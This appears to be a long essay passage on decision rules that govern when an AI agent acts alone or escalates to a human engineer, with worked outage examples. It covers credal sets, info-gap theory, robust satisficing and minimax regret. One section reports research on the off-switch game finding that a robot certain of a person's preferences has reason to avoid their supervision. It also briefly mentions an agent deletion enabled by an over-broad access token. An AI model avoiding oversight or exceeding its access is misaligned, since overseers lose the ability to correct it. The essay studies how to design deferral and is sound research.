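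Hill (2015), in *Confidence as a Source of Deferral*, finds two gaps in Bewley's approach. Bewley's approach gives no value to deferring, so a person can't use it to judge when the drawbacks of deferring have become too great. It also treats being sure as all or nothing, though people are surer of some beliefs than of others.

Hill's solution is to use several credal sets, one inside another. The smallest contains only the person's best guess. Larger sets support fewer conclusions, but the person can hold those conclusions with more confidence. The more important the decision, the larger the set the person must use. If one option is best throughout that set, they choose it. If none is, they defer, unless deferring means giving up more than they would accept to avoid deciding. In that case, they use their best guess.

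Suppose the agent's best guess is a 60% chance that the disk is full. For a minor internal service, it might use a range of 55% to 65%, and repairing the disk would be the better choice across the whole range. For the payment system, it might use 10% to 80%, and neither repair would be better across the whole range, so it would defer to an engineer. If the only engineer who could help was on a flight and waiting would be very expensive, the agent would use its best guess of 60% and repair the disk.

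Unlike every rule so far, Hill's account allows the scale of the losses to change the decision. If all the losses in the outage table were ten times larger, the threshold for *q* would still be 0.2, because only the ratios between the losses matter. The same is true of the four rules for a single credal set. Under Hill's account, the larger outage may call for a larger set, and the agent may then page where it would otherwise have acted.

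An agent may not need this extra caution. An engineer's hour costs about the same whichever service is down, so a more serious outage usually makes errors more expensive relative to questions, which by itself raises Chow's threshold. Hill's account makes an additional difference when the cost of asking also grows with the stakes, for example because most of that cost is downtime.

Hill's reason for deferring also differs from the one in standard economic models, where people delegate because someone else has better information. Hill's counterexample is an investor who pays a fund manager more than the manager's information is worth, which mutual fund data suggest is realistic. The investor may not feel sure enough to choose. Hill therefore sketches a model in which the value of deferring is the value of the other person's information plus the psychological relief of not having to decide while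 unsure.

Software presumably has no such psychological burden to avoid. A designer could substitute the amount the company would pay to have a person answerable for the decision, but that amount would be a policy choice that the theory doesn't determine. However, Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, defends the general approach as a guide to rational choice under severe uncertainty, not just as a description of how people behave.

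Some experts already report their beliefs in a suitable form. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) cites the UN climate panel's 2021 assessment of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The panel's best estimate was 3°C. It had high confidence that the figure was likely to be between 2.5°C and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it was very likely to be below 5°C. A planner making a minor decision could use all of these claims, while one designing a sea wall might drop the medium-confidence claim and allow for more than 5°C.

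### When the person's goals conflict

The sets so far describe uncertainty about the world, but an agent can also be unsure what its user wants. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies how this affects the agent's willingness to defer, building on the off-switch game of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In the game, a robot can make a change to the status quo, do nothing, or defer to a person, who either allows the change or switches the robot off. The robot's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, which it has to infer from their past choices.

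Suppose the change is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to the person, and the status quo is worth 0. If the robot acts, the expected value is 0. If it defers to someone who always chooses correctly, that person allows the good change and stops the bad one, so the expected value is 5. The robot should therefore defer if asking reduces the value by less than 5. If it were certain what the change was worth, it would gain nothing by asking.

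Benavoli and colleagues prove a general version of this. If deferring carries no penalty and the person chooses rationally, a robot that is uncertain what the person wants always does best by deferring. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, deferring is best for an uncertain robot only in some cases, and never for a certain one. In 1,000 simulations, robots learned a person's preferences from 30 error-prone choices. Those that kept only their best estimate of the preferences never deferred.

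These robots used ordinary probabilities, so the results support tracking uncertainty without requiring a credal set. The paper's argument about incomparable options comes closer to Levi's view. A customer service worker may care about both saving money and following the returns policy, with no fixed way to trade one against the other. If forced to choose, the worker may choose differently on different days. The robot treats this inconsistency as error, so if it is certain what the worker wants, it has a reason to avoid their supervision. Developers commonly train language models on forced choices between two answers, so Benavoli and colleagues think current training has the same flaw.

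Their remedy is to let people reply that they can't compare the options. The robot can then learn that the person has several goals, and it compares its actions on each goal separately. If the person is rational, no other action is better than deferring on every goal, so deferring always remains an option. Acting may remain an option too, and Benavoli and colleagues note that the robot is then left undecided. A designer would therefore still need a default like Bewley's.

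The paper also rejects the inference that the robot needs a credal set. A robot can learn that a person has conflicting goals using a single probability distribution. The result therefore supports escalating when the person's goals leave a choice open, which is common in agents' work, but it is not evidence for replacing a single distribution with a set.

### Where the bounds come from

A critic would object that an agent using a range of exactly 0.1 to 0.9 has replaced one made-up number with two. If the evidence doesn't justify a probability of exactly 0.5, it is hard to see how it could justify those exact endpoints. In *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga mentions the philosopher Scott Sturgeon's suggestion that the range should perhaps have vague boundaries. This may be a fair description of belief, but a trigger needs a definite boundary somewhere because an agent must either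 act or ask.

One reply is that the exact bounds seldom matter. In the outage example, any lower bound under 0.2 leads to paging. But rough single probabilities are usually good enough for the same reason, so this reply doesn't favour sets.

An agent can sometimes calculate bounds on a probability that it can't calculate exactly. Suppose two steps of a task each succeed 90% of the time, and the agent doesn't know whether their failures tend to occur together. The probability that both succeed must lie between 80% and 90%. For ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time, the range is 50% to 95%. This range uses only what the agent knows, whereas multiplying the ten probabilities to get 60% also assumes that the steps are independent.

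Statistical data can also supply bounds. *Statistics, imprecise probabilities, and possibilistic inferential models* (Martin, 2026) describes a method for calculating lower and upper probabilities with a guaranteed error rate. If a hypothesis is true, its upper probability will be 5% or less in at most 5% of samples. A false hypothesis will therefore get a lower probability of 95% or more in at most 5% of samples, which is the kind of error a cautious trigger should prevent.

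Martin goes further and argues that reliable probabilities from data must be imprecise. The argument relies on the "false confidence theorem", under which every method that turns data into a single probability distribution will too often give a high probability to some false hypotheses. One of Martin's examples concerns where a fitted line crosses zero. But the theorem proves only that such hypotheses exist, not that "this fix will work" is one of them, so a designer could accept the theorem and still use a single probability for that question.

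Martin's guarantee also depends on the statistical model being correct. An agent with a hundred records of the same fault can use the method, but one facing a new kind of fault has no such records and must either accept a very wide range or rely on somebody's judgement.

### Learning and refusing to learn

A very wide range has its own problem, which philosophers call belief inertia. If the agent starts with every probability from 0 to 1, no ordinary evidence will narrow the range. Under the usual rule for updating, the agent multiplies the odds at each probability in the set by the strength of the evidence. This leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, and the probabilities in between move but still fill the whole range.

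Walley accepted this for complete ignorance and recommended starting with a range nearly as wide. Suppose the agent in the outage example starts with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 that the fault is a known one (odds between 1 to 9 and 9 to 1). It then finds an error message that is ten times as common with known faults as with unfamiliar ones. The probability now ranges from about 0.53 to 0.99, and the agent applies the fix. Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that inertia is no problem for a large class of credal sets, but Vallinder thinks the difficulty is more widespread, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*.

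Even where learning is possible, its speed depends on the starting range, so arbitrary bounds matter. Raising the lower bound on *q* from 0.1 to 0.2 takes evidence that is 2.25 times as likely with a known fault as without one. Starting from 0.01, the evidence must be about 25 times as likely, and from 0.001, about 250 times. A designer who makes the range very wide to be safe may get an agent that keeps paging about a fault despite plenty of evidence that it is a known one.

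New information can also make a range wider, which is called dilation. The philosopher Roger White showed this with a puzzle about a painted coin, and something similar could happen in an outage. Suppose the agent knows that half of all such outages are known faults, so *q* is exactly 0.5. It can also read a status flag that has one value for known faults and another for unfamiliar ones, but nobody has recorded which value is which, and the agent has no idea. After the agent reads the flag, *q* could be anything from 0 to 1, whichever value the flag shows.

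Before reading the flag, the agent would apply the fix, with an expected loss of 30. After reading it, the agent would follow the worst-case rule and page whatever the flag said, with an average loss of 45. It would therefore do better not to read the flag, even though reading it is free. This can't happen with a single probability. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never raises the expected loss of an agent that uses it properly.

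Defenders of credal sets reply that the flag is relevant, because anyone who knew what 1 meant would learn the cause of the outage from it. On their view, the wider range reflects disagreement about what the flag means. This explains the widening, but the agent still loses an extra 15 units on average.

The agent can avoid the loss by choosing a plan before it reads the flag. At every probability in the original set, a plan to apply the fix whatever the flag reads beats a plan to page. The same approach deals with Elga's two bets. Elga originally claimed that no decision rule for credal sets could forbid refusing both, but he withdrew the claim in an erratum after other philosophers described a rule that does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that their rule has counterintuitive results in other problems. Another drawback of planning ahead is that the agent must keep to the plan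 after reading the flag, when its current set of probabilities, taken alone, would lead it to page.

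## The case for robustness over scenarios and info-gap theory

Credal sets still require someone to judge which probabilities the evidence allows. Planners facing deep uncertainty often start instead with the result they need. They set a minimum standard, such as enough water to get through a drought, and look for an option that meets it across a wide range of futures. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) call this "robust satisficing" in *What Makes A Good Decision?* and propose it as a standard of rational choice when probabilities have no clear meaning. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one.

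This kind of escalation trigger needs a limit on acceptable losses, which a company might take from a contract that penalises long outages. The agent acts if its action would keep losses within that limit across a wide enough range of scenarios, and otherwise it escalates.

### Robust Decision Making

Robert Lempert and colleagues developed Robust Decision Making at RAND around 2000. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) says the method aims to produce better decisions rather than better predictions. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle of four steps. Analysts and decision makers list the options, the goals and the uncertain factors. They run every option through a computer model many times under different assumptions. They then search the results for the conditions under which each option misses its goals, a step called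 scenario discovery. Finally, they weigh the options against each other or devise new ones that do better under those conditions.

Mogensen and Thorstad's *Tough enough?* (2022) illustrates the method with a climate study by Robalino and Lempert (2000). The study compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. Its model simulated many energy users whose choices affected the economy and, through it, each other's later choices. The researchers could give some inputs a single value, but for others, such as the effect of energy costs on economic growth, they had only a range. A search algorithm picked 1,611 combinations of inputs to represent a much larger number. The researchers then varied the five inputs that mattered most to the choice of policy and calculated each policy's regret in every scenario.

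The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if energy users had different preferences and either the technologies brought increasing returns to scale or people learned about them by adopting them. Robalino and Lempert brought in probabilities only after finding this, to map which ones would favour each policy. People who disagree about the probabilities can use such a map to see whether their disagreement affects the choice. In the outage example, two engineers who put the chance of a known fault at 40% and 90% don't need to agree, because the fix has the lower expected loss at both probabilities.

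### From a failing scenario to a trigger

The scenarios can be different values of a probability. The table below gives the expected losses in the outage example for five values of *q*, the probability of a known fault.

| Value of *q* | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the fix | 54 | 42 | 30 | 18 | 6 |
| Page the engineer | 49 | 47 | 45 | 43 | 41 |

With a loss limit of 45, the fix passes in four of the five scenarios and paging passes in three. With a limit of 50, the fix still passes in four, but paging passes in all five.

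The simplest trigger would make the agent page whenever the fix fails in any plausible scenario. At a limit of 45, the fix fails when *q* is 0.1, so the agent would page, even though paging fails both there and when *q* is 0.3. A trigger that tests only the agent's own action doesn't account for the consequences of asking. The agent can avoid this mistake by testing both options and choosing the one that passes in more scenarios.

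Scenario discovery is more useful when it describes failures in terms of conditions the agent can observe. Designers might run the fix in thousands of simulated outages, varying the traffic, the free disk space and the age of the latest software update. If nearly all the failures occur when traffic is more than three times its normal level and the update is less than an hour old, the agent can be set to page the engineer when both conditions hold, or when it can't check them. The agent doesn't have to estimate a probability, and engineers can read and challenge the rule, which is hard to do with a confidence score.

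Somebody still has to decide which failures are plausible enough to matter, and that takes a rough judgement of likelihood. Almost any repair fails under some imaginable condition, so an agent that escalated for every such condition would almost never act. The designers can at least make the judgement in advance, with more time and information than an agent has during an outage.

A simulation also contains only the faults its designers put into it. It would have caught the PocketOS deletion only if somebody had thought to include an access token with more authority than its purpose suggested. Robust Decision Making reduces this problem because analysts search the full range of inputs for counterexamples and encourage participants to suggest new futures and options. Language models may be able to help by writing scenarios. But Lempert, Popper and Bankes concede that nobody can identify every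 relevant factor beforehand.

The final step, revising the options, may help most. Perhaps the agent could try the fix on one server and page the engineer if it fails, with a loss of 5 for a known fault and 52 for an unfamiliar one. This option passes in four of the five scenarios at a limit of 45 and in all five at a limit of 50, matching the better original option at each limit. An agent with a single probability would also prefer it whenever *q* was between about 0.05 and 0.62. Any of the decision rules could use this better option, but people are more likely to think of it if their method has them look for the causes of failure.

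### How wrong can the estimate be?

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory for people who have a best estimate but don't know how far off it might be. As Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, explains, the method measures how wrong a model can be before an option stops giving an acceptable result. Let *q*₀ be the best estimate and *L* the loss limit. The robustness of an option is the largest error *α* for which

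loss ≤ *L* for every *q* from *q*₀ − *α* to *q*₀ + *α*

ignoring any values below 0 or above 1. If the agent's estimate is 0.8 and the limit is 45, the fix is acceptable as long as *q* is at least 0.25, so it tolerates an error of 0.55. Paging is acceptable only if *q* is at least 0.5, so it tolerates an error of 0.30. In general, when an option meets the limit at the estimate but not at every *q*, its robustness is

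fix: *α* = *q*₀ − (1 − *L*/60)

paging: *α* = *q*₀ − (5 − *L*/10)

| Loss limit | Error the fix tolerates | Error paging tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 45 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 48 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.63 | any |

The fix is more robust than paging when the limit is below 48, and less robust when it is above 48. A designer who lowered the limit to make the agent more careful would therefore get an agent that acted more often without asking. Paging always has a loss of at least 40, so it can't come in far below a strict limit, while the fix might do far better or somewhat worse.

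Ben-Haim regards such flips as a strength of the theory, because the right choice should depend on what people need. In a 2025 talk, *Info-Gap Theory*, he applied this to what he calls the innovation dilemma, a choice between a promising but unfamiliar policy and a more standard one. There is little reason to gamble on the new policy if the standard one reliably meets the need, but the new one may be worth the risk if the standard one clearly doesn't.

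The same thing happens in water planning. English and Welsh water companies allow for uncertainty with a safety margin called headroom. In *A Robustness Assessment Methodology for Water Resources Planning under Severe Uncertainty*, Korteling (2015) used info-gap theory to test plans against larger errors than the headroom method covers. Some plans that did worse under small errors did better under large ones, and some that looked good within the usual range failed just beyond it. A planner would want to know which plans fail just beyond the usual range, whatever decision rule they prefer.

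However, the estimate *q*₀ appears in the same way in both formulas, so it cancels out when the agent compares the two options. A trigger based on that comparison would in effect ignore the agent's best evidence. At a limit of 49, an agent that always chose the more robust option would page even if it put the chance of a known fault at 95%, where the expected loss is 3 for the fix and 40.5 for paging.

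Ben-Haim has a partial remedy called opportuneness, which measures the smallest error that would make an unexpectedly good result possible. With an estimate of 0.8, the fix could bring the expected loss down to 10 if *q* turned out to be only 0.03 higher, while paging could never bring it that low. Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness to choose between options with similar robustness, and at limits of 48 or 49 it would favour the fix. But a designer would have to decide how similar the options' robustness must be and what counts as an unexpectedly good result.

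### When info-gap is only a stricter threshold

A designer could instead fix the amount of error that an action must tolerate. This works in the simple case where asking costs *c* and a wrong action costs *w*. If *p*₀ is the agent's best estimate that it is right, and the expected loss from acting must not exceed *c*, then acting tolerates an error of

*α* = *p*₀ − (1 − *c*/*w*)

The term in brackets is Chow's threshold, so requiring a tolerance of at least 0.1 raises that threshold by 10 percentage points, much as equally wide credal sets did. For given costs, a higher estimate always means higher robustness, so the agent escalates the same cases it would under a stricter probability threshold.

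Measuring errors in proportion to the estimate, or to its distance from certainty, changes the robustness values but not how the cases rank. The ranking changes only if the likely size of the error differs between cases, as with the two fixes that had worked in 9 of 10 and 90 of 100 outages. Both estimates are 15 points above a threshold of 75%, but the standard error, which measures how far such an estimate tends to be off, is about 9.5 points for the first and 3 points for the second. The first estimate could therefore be about 1.6 standard errors too high before the true rate fell to the threshold, and the second could be 5 too high. A trigger that required a margin of 2 standard errors would escalate the first fix but not the second.

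Info-gap theory allows this kind of scaling, but the trigger improves because of the data from the 10 and 100 past outages. Without such records, the designer has to guess how unreliable each estimate is, just as they would have to guess the bounds of a credal set.

The method can be more useful when the uncertain quantity isn't a probability. With *q* at 0.8, the expected loss from the fix is 12, a fifth of the 60 that the agent would lose if the fault were unfamiliar. The 60 could rise to 225 before the expected loss passed 45. An engineer who doesn't know the chance of an unfamiliar fault spreading to the customer database may still know that the loss of the database would far exceed 225, and can conclude that the agent should escalate before attempting the fix.

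### The dispute over info-gap theory

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticised info-gap theory for many years. His two main objections in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007) are that the theory examines only values near an estimate that may be badly wrong, and that it is a form of maximin, the rule Abraham Wald proposed in the 1940s of choosing the option with the best worst case.

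To prove the point about maximin, Sniedovich treats info-gap as a game against nature. The decision maker chooses an option and claims an error tolerance, and nature then picks the worst value within that tolerance. If the option still meets the limit, the decision maker scores the tolerance claimed, and otherwise scores zero. In the outage example with a limit of 45, a decision maker who chooses the fix and claims 0.5 scores 0.5, because the worst value nature can pick is 0.3, where the loss is 42. Claiming 0.6 scores zero, because nature can then pick 0.2, where the loss is 48. The best possible score with the fix is 0.55, which is its info-gap robustness.

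Ben-Haim replies that the two methods suit different kinds of information. A worst-case analysis needs a meaningful worst case, and people often can't say which extreme cases are possible. Info-gap theory doesn't require them to. This fairly describes how people use the two methods, but it doesn't refute the proof, in which the range of values considered depends on the tolerance claimed. The proof clearly holds for an escalation trigger, since requiring a tolerance of 0.1 in the act-or-ask case gives the same decisions as applying the worst-case rule to a credal set that extends 0.1 either side of the estimate.

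A method can be a form of maximin and still be good, and Sniedovich notes that engineers use maximin widely and properly. The objection about the neighbourhood of the estimate is more damaging. Sniedovich proves that an option's robustness stays the same when the full range of possibilities becomes much larger, as long as that range extends a little beyond the error the option tolerates. Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) compares the calculation to inflating a balloon centred on the estimate until it first touches a point where the option fails, and calls everything outside the balloon a "No Man's Land" that has no effect on the result.

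This could mislead an agent. Suppose its best estimate of traffic is 100 requests a second. One repair works only from 80 to 120 requests, and another works at every level except between 105 and 110. The first tolerates an error of 20 and the second an error of only 5, so the first is more robust in Ben-Haim's sense. That makes it the right choice if the estimate is usually within 15 of the truth, but a very bad one if traffic could be anything from 0 to 1,000.

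The result can also change a great deal when the estimates change. Sniedovich works through a case with two investments and a minimum return of 10. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, the theory recommends putting 60% of the money in the first investment, with a robustness of about 7.2. If they are 20 and 20, it recommends an even split, with a robustness of about 14.1. Someone facing severe uncertainty has no good reason to trust either pair, and Sniedovich argues that if they did, the uncertainty wouldn't be severe.

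Ben-Haim was answering a later version of this objection, *Fooled by Local Robustness* (Sniedovich, 2012). He replies that people should trust an option only near the estimate if it tolerates only small errors, but can trust it over a wide range if it tolerates very large ones. The analyst judges whether a given robustness is large enough.

That judgement needs some idea of how large the errors are likely to be. In 2009 Hall and Harvey, two British researchers who applied the theory to flood management, added an assumption that values become less likely the further they are from the estimate. An Environment Agency report the same year called it paradoxical to rely on such an assumption under severe uncertainty. Sniedovich points out that the assumption doesn't appear in Ben-Haim's own work, which presents the theory as free of likelihoods.

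Sniedovich's dilemma overlooks estimates that are informative but not reliable enough to support a single probability. An agent with a rough diagnosis often has an estimate of this kind. The objection is also weaker when the only unknown is one probability, because the error can't exceed 1 and an option that tolerates an error of 0.55 covers much of the range. It is stronger when the agent may have misunderstood the situation altogether, for example because it has not checked what access a token actually grants.

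### Is good enough a good bet?

Ben-Haim also has an argument for robustness that doesn't depend on how good the estimate is. He says that in many cases the more robust option is also more likely to meet the standard, even if nobody knows the probabilities. This holds in the outage example. At a limit of 45, the fix is acceptable whenever *q* is at least 0.25 and paging whenever *q* is at least 0.5, so the fix is at least as likely to be acceptable, whatever the probabilities of different values of *q*. At a limit of 50, paging is always acceptable, so it is at least as likely to be acceptable as the fix.

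The argument works here because both options get worse as *q* falls. It doesn't work for the earlier choice between a repair for a full disk and a repair for an attack, where each does well when the other does badly. In that case, the more robust repair is the one the estimate favours, so if the estimate favours the wrong repair, the robustness comparison will too.

An option that is more likely to stay within a limit can also have higher losses on average. If *q* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, only paging is certain to stay within 50, but its average expected loss is 45, compared with 30 for the fix. Ben-Haim cites evidence that foraging animals and investors behave as the theory recommends, in settings where competition eliminates those who bet badly. An animal that finds too little food dies, so reaching a minimum matters more to it than a high average. But a company that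 handles hundreds of outages a year usually cares about its total losses, unless a single bad outage could ruin it or break a contract.

The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad defend robust satisficing on different grounds. They think it is unwise to choose an option because it is best under one best-guess probability if it would be terrible under many others that the evidence allows. They make a similar complaint about the usual rules for credal sets. E-admissibility needs only one probability in the set to make an option permissible, and the worst-case rule considers only the most pessimistic one. A robustness rule takes account of how much of the set supports each option.

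But it isn't obvious how to measure "how much of the set" without weighting the probabilities in it, and weights look like probabilities of probabilities. Averaging with those weights would produce the single number the method was supposed to avoid. The outage example shows how much the result depends on the weights. With a limit of 45, the fix passes in four of the five scenarios, or 80%. If the designer adds scenarios for *q* of 0.05 and 0.15, the fix passes in four of seven, or 57%. A trigger that required 75% would switch from acting to escalating, although nothing about the outage had changed.

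Mogensen and Thorstad reply that, on one view of imprecise belief, no member of a credal set is the true probability, so the weights don't express how likely each member is to be true. They admit that this may not persuade everyone, since planners often write as though there were a true but unknown probability. They think the problem is harder to avoid when the scenarios are states of the world, because exactly one of those is true. Robust Decision Making usually uses scenarios of this kind, and so would an agent whose scenarios described traffic levels and software updates.

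They also explain why an agent should count the scenarios in which an option is good enough instead of those in which it is best. They compare the probabilities in a credal set to voters. Choosing the option that is best for the largest share resembles an ordinary election, in which similar candidates can split the vote. Their example is a climate policy, but the same could happen in an outage. If 60% of the set favours the fix and 40% favours paging the engineer, the agent applies the fix. If it then thinks of a second, almost identical fix, the 60% may split evenly between the two, and the agent pages the engineer. An agent can list its possible actions in many ways, so a trigger this sensitive to the list would be unreliable.

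Counting the scenarios in which each option is good enough resembles approval voting, in which people may vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Adding another version of the fix doesn't lower the first version's count, provided the standard for good enough is fixed, such as a loss of no more than 45. Lempert and colleagues usually define good enough by regret, which depends on the best option available, so adding an option can make an acceptable one unacceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore reject that definition. They add that a catastrophe nothing could have prevented would have zero regret, even though it is still a catastrophe.

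They don't claim to have settled the matter, because other voting methods also avoid some of the faults of ordinary elections and need no standard of what is good enough. They add that nobody yet knows whether robust satisficing leads to better long-term policy, because the results will take decades. An agent's decisions often produce results the same night, so a company could test such a trigger on its own past outages, although few of those would involve the unfamiliar faults that matter most.

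## The case for regret and worst-case rules

Robustness rules still require someone to choose a limit on acceptable losses. Two older rules need only a table of options, scenarios and losses. Wald's maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The two rules pick different options in the outage example.

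| | Largest loss | Regret if the fault is known | Regret if the fault is unfamiliar | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the fix | 60 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Page the engineer | 50 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Maximin pages the engineer because 50 is less than 60. Minimax regret applies the fix because 10 is less than 40.

Both options do worst when the fault is unfamiliar, so the losses for a known fault don't affect the choice under maximin. The agent would still page if the loss from a needless page were 4 or 49 instead of 40. Minimax regret counts that loss because it compares each option with the best one in the same scenario, and the best loss for a known fault is 0.

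The same difference appears with credal sets. When *q*, the probability of a known fault, can only be bounded between 0.1 and 0.9, the worst-case rule (Gamma-minimax) selects paging. Minimax regret selects the fix, because the largest regret is 5 for the fix and 35 for paging.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give another argument for regret. Suppose the table had a third column for a power failure across the whole data centre, with a loss of 500 if the agent tries the fix first and 499 if it pages. Under maximin, the agent would page to avoid one extra unit of loss, even if the fix were better in every other scenario. Under minimax regret, trying the fix adds a regret of only 1 in this column, so the choice depends on the other scenarios.

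In another test, on random tables with three options, two equally likely scenarios and losses between 0 and 1, the average loss was 0.343 under maximin and 0.329 under minimax regret. The best possible rule for these tables, which picks the option with the lowest average loss across the two scenarios, would give 0.325. Minimax regret therefore did nearly as well as a rule that used the true probabilities, at least in tables this simple.

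### Manski's case for regret in public policy

Much of minimax regret's present popularity is due to the economist Charles Manski. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of methods for choosing policies from data, describes minimax rules, usually applied to regret, as the most widely used approach in theoretical work since a 2004 paper by Manski. Governments often have data that narrow down a policy's effect without fixing it. If they also have no credible way to assign probabilities within the remaining range, maximin can make the data useless.

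*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) gives an example. A planner knows that average welfare under the current policy is, say, 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A vote shows how many people would be better off under a new policy, but not by how much. In the worst case, the supporters gain almost nothing and the opponents lose everything, so the new policy could always turn out worse. A maximin planner therefore keeps the current policy even if 95% of people prefer the new one, whereas a minimax-regret planner adopts the new policy if more than 60% prefer it.

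The review also suggests interpreting the largest regret as the most a policymaker might have to pay in compensation for a wrong choice. A company could use the same idea to limit how much worse an agent's decision might look in hindsight than the best available one. This is a reason to care about regret, but it doesn't show that regret matters more than total losses. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) lists minimax regret alongside maximin and expected welfare as reasonable criteria, without claiming that rationality requires any one of them.

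Regret can also be hard to calculate. According to *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025), researchers have exact minimax-regret rules for very few problems that involve learning from samples. This does not affect a two-by-two table like the outage example. According to *Producing Policy Recommendations*, the standard versions of these rules also assume that the data come from the population to which the policy will apply. This is a more serious problem for an agent, because an unfamiliar fault breaks the assumption.

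### Options that nobody chooses

The best-known objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice between two others, even if nobody picks the new one. Suppose the agent in the outage example could also roll the whole service back to last week's version, with a loss of 100 for a known fault and 15 for an unfamiliar one. The lowest possible loss for an unfamiliar fault is now 15 instead of 50, which raises the regret of every other option by 35 when the fault is unfamiliar.

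| | Regret if the fault is known | Regret if the fault is unfamiliar | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the fix | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Page the engineer | 40 | 35 | 40 |
| Roll back | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The agent now pages, although neither the fix nor the page has changed. Anderson and Zachary show that one can make any option win this way if it is the single best in at least one scenario. They worry that firms competing for public contracts could exploit this by proposing projects they don't expect anyone to choose. Language-model agents often write their own lists of options, so whether an agent asks for help could depend on whether its list happens to include a rollback.

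In reply, decision theorists can point to eight axioms, found by the economist Jörg Stoye, that together imply minimax regret. Under one of them, if each scenario has an existing option at least as good as a new one, adding the new option can't change the choice unless the new option is itself chosen. The axiom doesn't cover the rollback, which is much better than any other option when the fault is unfamiliar. Because the rollback is available, most of the loss from such a fault is avoidable, and someone who cares about avoidable losses might reasonably take that into account.

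Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one, which makes the result harder to manipulate. But they prove that preventing this manipulation entirely would reintroduce probabilities. If a rule compares three or more options by a continuous function of their regrets, and changing one option never reverses the order of two others, the rule must be equivalent to minimising expected loss under some set of probabilities.

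A designer can avoid the problem by having the agent only ever compare its proposed action with escalating, but this doesn't help when several cases arise at once. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, going ahead with a project loses 3 in one scenario and 0 in another, while not going ahead loses 0 in the first and 4 in the second. Maximin and minimax regret both recommend going ahead with a single project. With two identical projects, however, they recommend only one, because the largest loss is then 4, compared with 6 for both and 8 for neither. An agent could therefore act on two cases if it took them one at a time, but escalate one of them if it took them together.

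Both rules also depend heavily on the list of scenarios. If a designer added a fault for which the fix had a loss of 100 and paging had a loss of 50, the fix's largest regret would rise to 50 and the agent would page, however unlikely the fault was.

### The same decision in every case

An escalation trigger has to separate the cases an agent should handle from those it should hand over. Suppose there are only two scenarios, one where the agent is right and one where it is wrong. Let *c* be the loss from asking and *w* the larger loss from an error.

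| | Agent is right | Agent is wrong | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | *w* | *w* | *w* − *c* |
| Ask | *c* | *c* | *c* | *c* |

Under maximin, the agent asks whenever

*w* > *c*

Under minimax regret, it asks when *w* − *c* is greater than *c*, which means

*w* > 2*c*

Both rules depend only on how bad an error is compared with a question. If an error is four times as bad, both rules make the agent ask every time, even when it is almost certainly right. If an error is only 1.5 times as bad, maximin still makes the agent ask every time, while minimax regret makes it act every time, even when it is almost certainly wrong. For any fixed ratio, the agent's coverage (the share of cases it decides itself) is therefore either 0 or 100%.

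The minimax-regret condition is the same one that Chow's rule gives an agent that always puts its chance of being right at 50%. An agent that uses minimax regret is therefore in effect assigning the same probability to every case.

These rules do separate cases with different losses, so they could still help sort actions by type. An agent might read log files without asking but always ask before deleting a database. If deleting the wrong database is a thousand times as bad as asking a question, Chow's threshold is 99.9%, and checking that an agent is calibrated at that level would take thousands of similar cases, so always asking may be sensible there. But these rules give little help in deciding which of an agent's many low-stakes, reversible steps it should ask about.

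Random choice lowers the largest regret without solving this problem. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that when randomising is allowed and either of two options might be better, minimax regret always recommends choosing between them at random. In the simple case above, the agent should ask with probability 1 − *c*/*w*. This number equals Chow's threshold, but here it is the share of cases the agent escalates, chosen at random. In the outage example, the agent would page 20% of the time, which lowers the largest expected regret from 10 to 8. A health service might sensibly split patients between two treatments this way and learn which works better. It would be harder to explain to an engineer why the agent woke them for one outage and not for another just like it.

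The rules can separate cases only if the scenarios or their losses differ from case to case. One way to achieve this is to give each case its own lower and upper probability that the agent is right, *p*₋ and *p*₊. Minimax regret then lets the agent act if

(*p*₋ + *p*₊)/2 ≥ 1 − *c*/*w*

This is Chow's threshold applied to the midpoint of the range. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives a similar rule for deciding whom to treat when hidden differences between patients make a treatment's effect uncertain. If randomised decisions are not allowed, the rule is to treat a patient when the midpoint of the possible effects is above zero.

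Under the regret rule, the upper probability matters as much as the lower one, unlike in the earlier rules for credal sets. The two fixes that had worked in 9 of 10 and 90 of 100 outages have lower bounds of about 61% and 84% and upper bounds of about 99% and 94%, so their midpoints are about 80% and 89%. With a threshold of 75%, the agent applies both fixes, as a careful user of single probabilities would. Under the worst-case rule, it would ask about the first. The bounds still depend on records of past outages.

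### Choosing what to ask

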